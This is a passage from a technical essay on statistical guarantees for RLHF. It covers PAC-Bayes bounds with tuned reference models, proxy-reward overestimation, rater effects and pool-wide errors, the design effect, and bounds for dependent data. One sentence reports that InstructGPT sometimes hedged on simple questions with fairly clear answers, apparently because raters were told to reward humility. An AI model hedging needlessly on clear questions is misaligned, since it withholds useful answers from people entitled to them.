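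The argument also works for distributions over responses. Here the localized prior is π₀ reweighted by exp(r*/β₁), with the true reward in place of the proxy. It doesn't depend on the comparisons, and the tuned reference model is its counterpart computed from data. Suppose that on responses from π₀ the errors of r̂ are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, and independent of r*. Repeating Catoni's substitution in the response-level inequality gives

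E_π[r̂ − r*] ≤ s²/β₁ + s·√(2·KL(π||π_ref)).

The first term is the penalty for tuning the reference model on the same scores. With s = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.2, the expression is the corrected limit from the earlier Gaussian example, and its first term is 0.2.

If the developer adds a second round with β₂ = 1, the total inverse temperature is 6, and r̂ overstates the true reward by 0.24 on the final policy's responses. The localized limit on this overstatement is 0.29, while measuring KL from π₀ gives 0.54. Measuring KL from the reference model without the added term for its dependence on the feedback would give 0.09, which is below the actual overstatement. So a developer who knows β₁ and s can reuse the scores and get a tighter limit than by measuring KL from π₀.

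### Why ordinary fine-tuning does not qualify

These calculations assume that the first round reweighted π₀ by a known multiple of the same r̂. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely does this. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses has no β₁. DPO has one, but the learning rate and the number of passes over the data also determine how far the model moves.

A tuned reference model is always equal to π₀ reweighted by exp(s(x, y)), where s(x, y) is now the log-ratio ln(π_ref(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). But this log-ratio need not be a multiple of r̂, and it may contain noise from individual labels that r̂ averages out. The term s²/β₁ would then be wrong. A developer with the weights of both models can check this by plotting the log-ratio against r̂ for many responses to one prompt. If the first round was an exact reweighting, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β₁.

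A developer could approximately satisfy the condition without fine-tuning by sampling many responses from π₀ and choosing one with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β₁). This is slow because every answer requires many samples, and the number needed grows as β₁ gets smaller.

Catoni shows how to assign an effective temperature to any posterior over weights by finding the Gibbs prior with the same expected error rate, and how to estimate that temperature from data. In principle, this would give an ordinary trained model an inverse temperature. But the estimate again relies on Gibbs distributions over the weights, and a model trained until it makes almost no errors may correspond to an inverse temperature far above the prior's limit of about m/2.

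Catoni's substitution also relies on each predictor's empirical risk being correct on average over datasets. The response-level version likewise requires the errors of r̂ to have mean zero, which would not hold if every dataset shared the same bias.

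## Reference models tuned by the same raters on different data

If a developer freezes the reference model before collecting new comparisons, none of the new labels can have influenced it. But the new labels often come from the same raters, who will repeat some of the errors they made the first time, and the reference model was trained on those errors.

### Three parts of the proxy's error

Suppose the raters come from a pool, such as the people whom a company recruits through its vendors and trains with one set of guidelines. The error of the proxy reward on a response, e = r̂ − r*, then has three parts:

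- label noise, which would come out differently if the same rater judged the same pair again;
- rater effects, which are habits that a rater carries from one judgement to the next but that differ between raters, such as a dislike of bullet points;
- pool-wide error, which remains after averaging over everyone in the pool.

New labels from the same raters have new label noise but the same rater effects. Labels from new raters in the same pool have new rater effects too, but they still share the pool-wide error, however many raters contribute. The usual model of preference data does not include these distinctions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it assumes all raters share one preference mechanism.

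The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two errors that a whole pool of raters can easily share: seeing longer answers as more helpful and preferring a fluent wrong answer. Its suggested remedies include length-controlled evaluation, fact-checking and expert labels, all of which go beyond collecting more of the same judgements.

Guidelines can also cause an error shared by a whole pool of raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. The model sometimes hedged on simple questions with a fairly clear answer, and the researchers suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. New raters with the same guidelines would probably have made the same error.

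Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions are another source. Raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately. They have no direct evidence for this hypothesis from preference raters, but they calculate its effect. If 20% of the labels come from stressed raters, who choose the validating response 15 percentage points more often than other raters, its overall share rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. An exact reward model would then score that response 0.12 higher relative to the other. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving it would rise by a factor of 3.3.

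### The Gaussian example with fresh labels

In the Gaussian example, the developer tuned the reference model on r̂ at an inverse temperature of 5. The error variance was 0.04, and r̂ overstated the true reward by 0.2 on the reference model's responses. Suppose 0.01 of this variance recurs whenever the same raters label again, with 0.006 from rater effects and 0.004 from pool-wide error. The other 0.03 is label noise.

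The developer fits a new reward model to fresh labels from the same raters. Tuning raised the average of any quantity by 5 times its covariance with the old score. The new model's error has a covariance of 0.01 with the old score, so the new model overestimates the gain from tuning by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

| Labels behind the reward model | Measured gain over π₀ | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| The labels that tuned the reference model | 1.00 | 0.20 |
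| Fresh labels, same raters | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Fresh labels, new raters from the pool | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Labels that share no errors with the pool | 0.80 | 0 |

A developer could observe the first three gains and infer how much of the original gain came from label noise and rater effects. Anyone who only has labels from the pool cannot observe the last 0.02.

Collecting more labels from the same raters cannot lower the 0.05 term. It only reduces the noise in the new reward model, which helps for policies further from the reference model. The bound on the overestimate is 0.05 + 0.2·√(2·KL(π||π_ref)) with the original error variance and 0.05 + 0.1·√(2·KL(π||π_ref)) with unlimited labels.

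The overestimate also grows with each round of tuning. If a company tunes its reference model four times at this inverse temperature, each time on fresh labels from the same raters, the recurring error adds 0.2 to the overestimate. This is the same amount that reusing the labels once adds, although the true reward has risen four times as much.

### A valid bound on agreement with these raters

The bounds on predictors have a similar limitation. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models data collection as picking a rater at random from a fixed group for each comparison. If the prompts and responses are also drawn independently, the comparisons are independent, and Maurer's bound applies with m equal to the number of labels.

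The bound holds even if we tuned the prior on earlier labels from the same raters, because once we fix the group of raters, the new labels are independent of the old ones. So the 37% limit in the sample-splitting example still holds if the same raters judged both halves of the data. But it applies only to the error rate on new comparisons judged by these raters.

As an extreme case, suppose that every rater always chooses the longer response. A reference model tuned on last month's labels has learned to score responses by length, and the developer uses this rule as both prior and posterior. The rule orders all 10,000 of this month's comparisons correctly, and Maurer's full bound then limits its true error rate to below 0.1%. The bound is correct, but it would be just as tight if longer responses were usually worse.

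### The design effect

A developer usually wants to know how a model would do with people other than its raters. The raters are then a sample from a pool, and labels from the same rater are no longer independent. If a rater likes short answers and the model ranks long ones higher, the model will tend to misorder many of that rater's comparisons.

Let σ² be the variance of the loss on one comparison, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses on two comparisons by the same rater. If a rater makes n comparisons, the variance of their total loss is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². This is larger than for independent comparisons by a factor of

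1 + (n − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect.

With 10,000 labels from 20 raters, the average number of labels per rater, n, is 500. If ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 26, and the labels are equivalent to about 385 independent ones. Even unlimited labels from these 20 raters would be equivalent to no more than 20/0.05, or 400.

Even a correlation of 0.05 can matter when there are few raters. If the model misorders 25% of comparisons overall, learning that it misordered one of a rater's comparisons raises the chance that it misorders another to only 29%. But its error rate then varies between raters with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the average over 20 raters can easily be 4 points away from the pool's average, compared with less than 1 point for 10,000 independent labels.

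The 0.05 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. They apply the same formula to clusters of raters who work under shared conditions and give one label each. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters give an average only as precise as about 48 independent raters would. The design effect measures this loss of precision, but not how far a bias shared by all raters shifts the average.

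### PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data

The design effect describes the variance of an average, but the proof of a PAC-Bayes bound needs a limit on the exponential moment, which depends on the whole distribution of the errors. So a developer can't simply put m = 385 into Maurer's bound.

Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, proved a bound that allows dependence. They draw a graph in which a line joins any two examples that are not independent, then sort the examples into groups with no lines inside any group. The ordinary bound holds within each group, and the results can be combined. If χ* is the smallest number of groups needed (with fractional membership allowed), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

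kl(L̂(Q) || L(Q)) ≤ (χ*/m)·(KL(Q||P) + ln((m + χ*)/(δχ*))).

A line joins every pair of labels from the same rater, so a group can contain only one label per rater. With 20 raters and 500 labels each, this takes 500 groups of 20, and m/χ* is 20. The bound therefore treats the 10,000 labels as 20, however strong or weak the correlation is. Even with Q = P and δ = 0.05, a model that misorders 25% of the comparisons could have a true error rate of 63%. Counting each rater as one record in Maurer's bound is no better in practice, because the simplified form allows a gap of 0.36 between the observed and true error rates when Q = P.

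The same 10,000 labels are much more useful if more people supply them. The table assumes ρ = 0.05 for the effective sample size, and a KL of 300 nats and δ = 0.05 for the simplified form of the bound.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Effective sample | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 385 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,681 | 1.24 |
| 500 | 20 | 5,128 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 8,333 | 0.28 |
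| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.12 |

To use this bound, the developer must know who made each comparison. All comparisons must also have the same marginal distribution, which fails if, for example, some raters only see medical prompts. Ralaivola and colleagues extend the result to such cases in an appendix.

The raters must also be independent of one another. OpenAI answered the InstructGPT labelers' questions in a shared chat room. If that makes every pair of labels dependent, χ* equals m and the whole dataset counts as a single example.

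When the target is the judgement of new raters, the prior must be independent of the current raters as well as of their new labels. A reference model tuned on the same raters' earlier comparisons fails this condition, even though no label was reused. It is a valid prior when the target is these raters' own judgement.

Other bounds for dependent data fit this problem less well. Zitouni and colleagues' bound depends on the mixing time, the number of steps before a process is nearly independent of its starting point. Such a bound could suit an error that comes and goes, such as fatigue. But a rater's fixed habit affects the 500th judgement as much as the first, so the process never becomes independent of it. Zitouni and colleagues also mention earlier bounds based on martingales, which compare each outcome with its expected value given the past. A rater's past judgements reveal the rater's habits,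 so such a bound would again mostly measure agreement with the same people.

### Tests on raters who supplied no training data

For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, made the comparisons and did the main evaluations. The reference model learned from the demonstrations and the reward model from the comparisons, so the two had different data from the same people. The researchers also chose the reference model by its reward-model score, so that choice depended partly on the comparisons.

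The researchers tested whether their reward models depended on particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time, with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of labelers in the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so neither accuracy could have been much higher.

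The gap of 2.8 points suggests that rater effects were small. But the reward models started from the fine-tuned model, which had learned from the whole team's demonstrations. Unless the researchers retrained that model for each group, the held-out labelers had already influenced it, and the gap may underestimate rater effects.

The researchers also hired a separate group of labelers from the same vendors. These labelers did not take the usual screening test and produced no training data, but they also strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's. This is good evidence against overfitting to individual labelers, though it can't rule out errors that people from the same vendors share.

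Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found much larger effects when people wrote the examples themselves. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised the accuracy of the language model BERT on three language-understanding datasets, by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA, 1.6 on MNLI and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, though the last gain was not statistically significant. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from the text alone.

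They then tested the model on writers it had not trained on, using five groups of five writers from each dataset, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups. On the other two datasets it fell for about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI. Many of these differences were within the variation between runs.

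To check whether some writers' questions were harder, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of one writer's examples into the training set while keeping the size of the set constant. Accuracy on that writer's other examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so it had been low because the model hadn't learned the writer's style, not because the questions were harder. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which has far more examples, spread more evenly among writers.

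Preference raters leave fewer traces in the data because they choose between texts that a model wrote. The result is more relevant to demonstrations, because the reference model learns from them to write like the labelers. If the same labelers later prefer responses that resemble their own writing, that preference will raise the reference model's score.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studies differences between preference raters using PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored model responses from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on data from 1,113 participants predicted the preferences of 278 others with 64.0% accuracy. The paper also reports a figure of 68.3%, but under a different evaluation protocol, so the difference between the two doesn't measure rater effects.

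Raj also fitted a separate straight line for each rater to convert the reward model's output into that rater's scores. This reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6% compared with one line for all raters. The reduction was 7.6% when the test scores were given after the scores used for fitting, so the differences between raters persist.

Most of the gain came from differences in raters' baselines, and these cancel when one person compares two responses. Someone who scores everything 10 points higher still prefers the same response. PRISM therefore shows that raters have stable habits, but the line-fitting doesn't measure the habits that change preference labels. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender had a detectable effect, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation in baselines. A demographically balanced team is therefore no substitute for new raters.

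Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, examined the five most active raters in a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At least one rater disagreed with the others on 49% of the comparisons, and each rater agreed with the majority vote 81–87% of the time. These figures mix label noise with rater effects. Separating the two requires the same person to judge the same pair more than once, and Dong and colleagues note that a person's consistency is hard to measure in preference datasets without such repeats. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's data had only one label.

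### Splitting by rater

Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for the training and test sets. For a bound, a developer can divide the raters into two groups before training starts. One group's labels tune the reference model, and the other group's labels fit r̂ or enter the bound. Comparisons that share a prompt still have to stay on the same side of the split.

The second group must not have written any of the demonstrations either, because the reference model would have learned from those.

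In the Gaussian example, splitting by rater lowers the overestimate from 0.05 to 0.02, but each reward model then learns from fewer raters. Splitting 20 raters into two groups of ten doubles the variance from rater effects. Ten raters with 500 labels each give about as much information as 193 independent labels, so a held-out error rate could easily be off by 6 points. A gap as small as InstructGPT's 2.8 points would be hard to detect.

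Uneven workloads worsen the problems with splitting raters into separate groups for tuning and testing. One person wrote 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, so the data from any group containing that person would largely reflect one writer's habits. Rotating the groups, as OpenAI did, tests on every rater's data, but it evaluates several models instead of the one the developer will release.

Hiring more raters and collecting fewer labels from each is more efficient. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 labels from 200 new raters are equivalent to about 833 independent labels, more than twice as many as 10,000 labels from 20 raters. But each new rater needs training, and OpenAI kept its team small because close communication was easier with a few full-time people. Differential privacy for each rater would avoid the split, but the reference model would then learn almost nothing.

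### When the pool's judgement is the target

A shared pool of raters does no harm if the developer wants the model to agree with that pool, as when a publisher wants a model to follow its editors' house style. If r* is defined as the average judgement of these raters, rater effects and pool-wide errors are zero by definition, and only label noise remains. The reference model can then learn from the same raters, and the bound requires only fresh labels.

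The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, similarly presents its method as a way to align a model with a specific reference group for a specific application. The researchers explicitly don't claim that their labelers, or OpenAI's researchers and customers, are the right source of preferences.

This defence assumes that the pool has a stable judgement to agree with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels are not preferences, because people answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned systematically in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on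 a 100-point scale. So the pool's judgement can depend heavily on who is in it, and a bound for one set of raters may mean little after the company replaces some of them.

The defence also fails when the developer uses raters only to find out something else, such as whether an answer is correct. If the developer would correct a label after a fact-checker overturned the rater's choice, the raters' judgement is not the target, and the remaining 0.02 in the Gaussian example is a real error.
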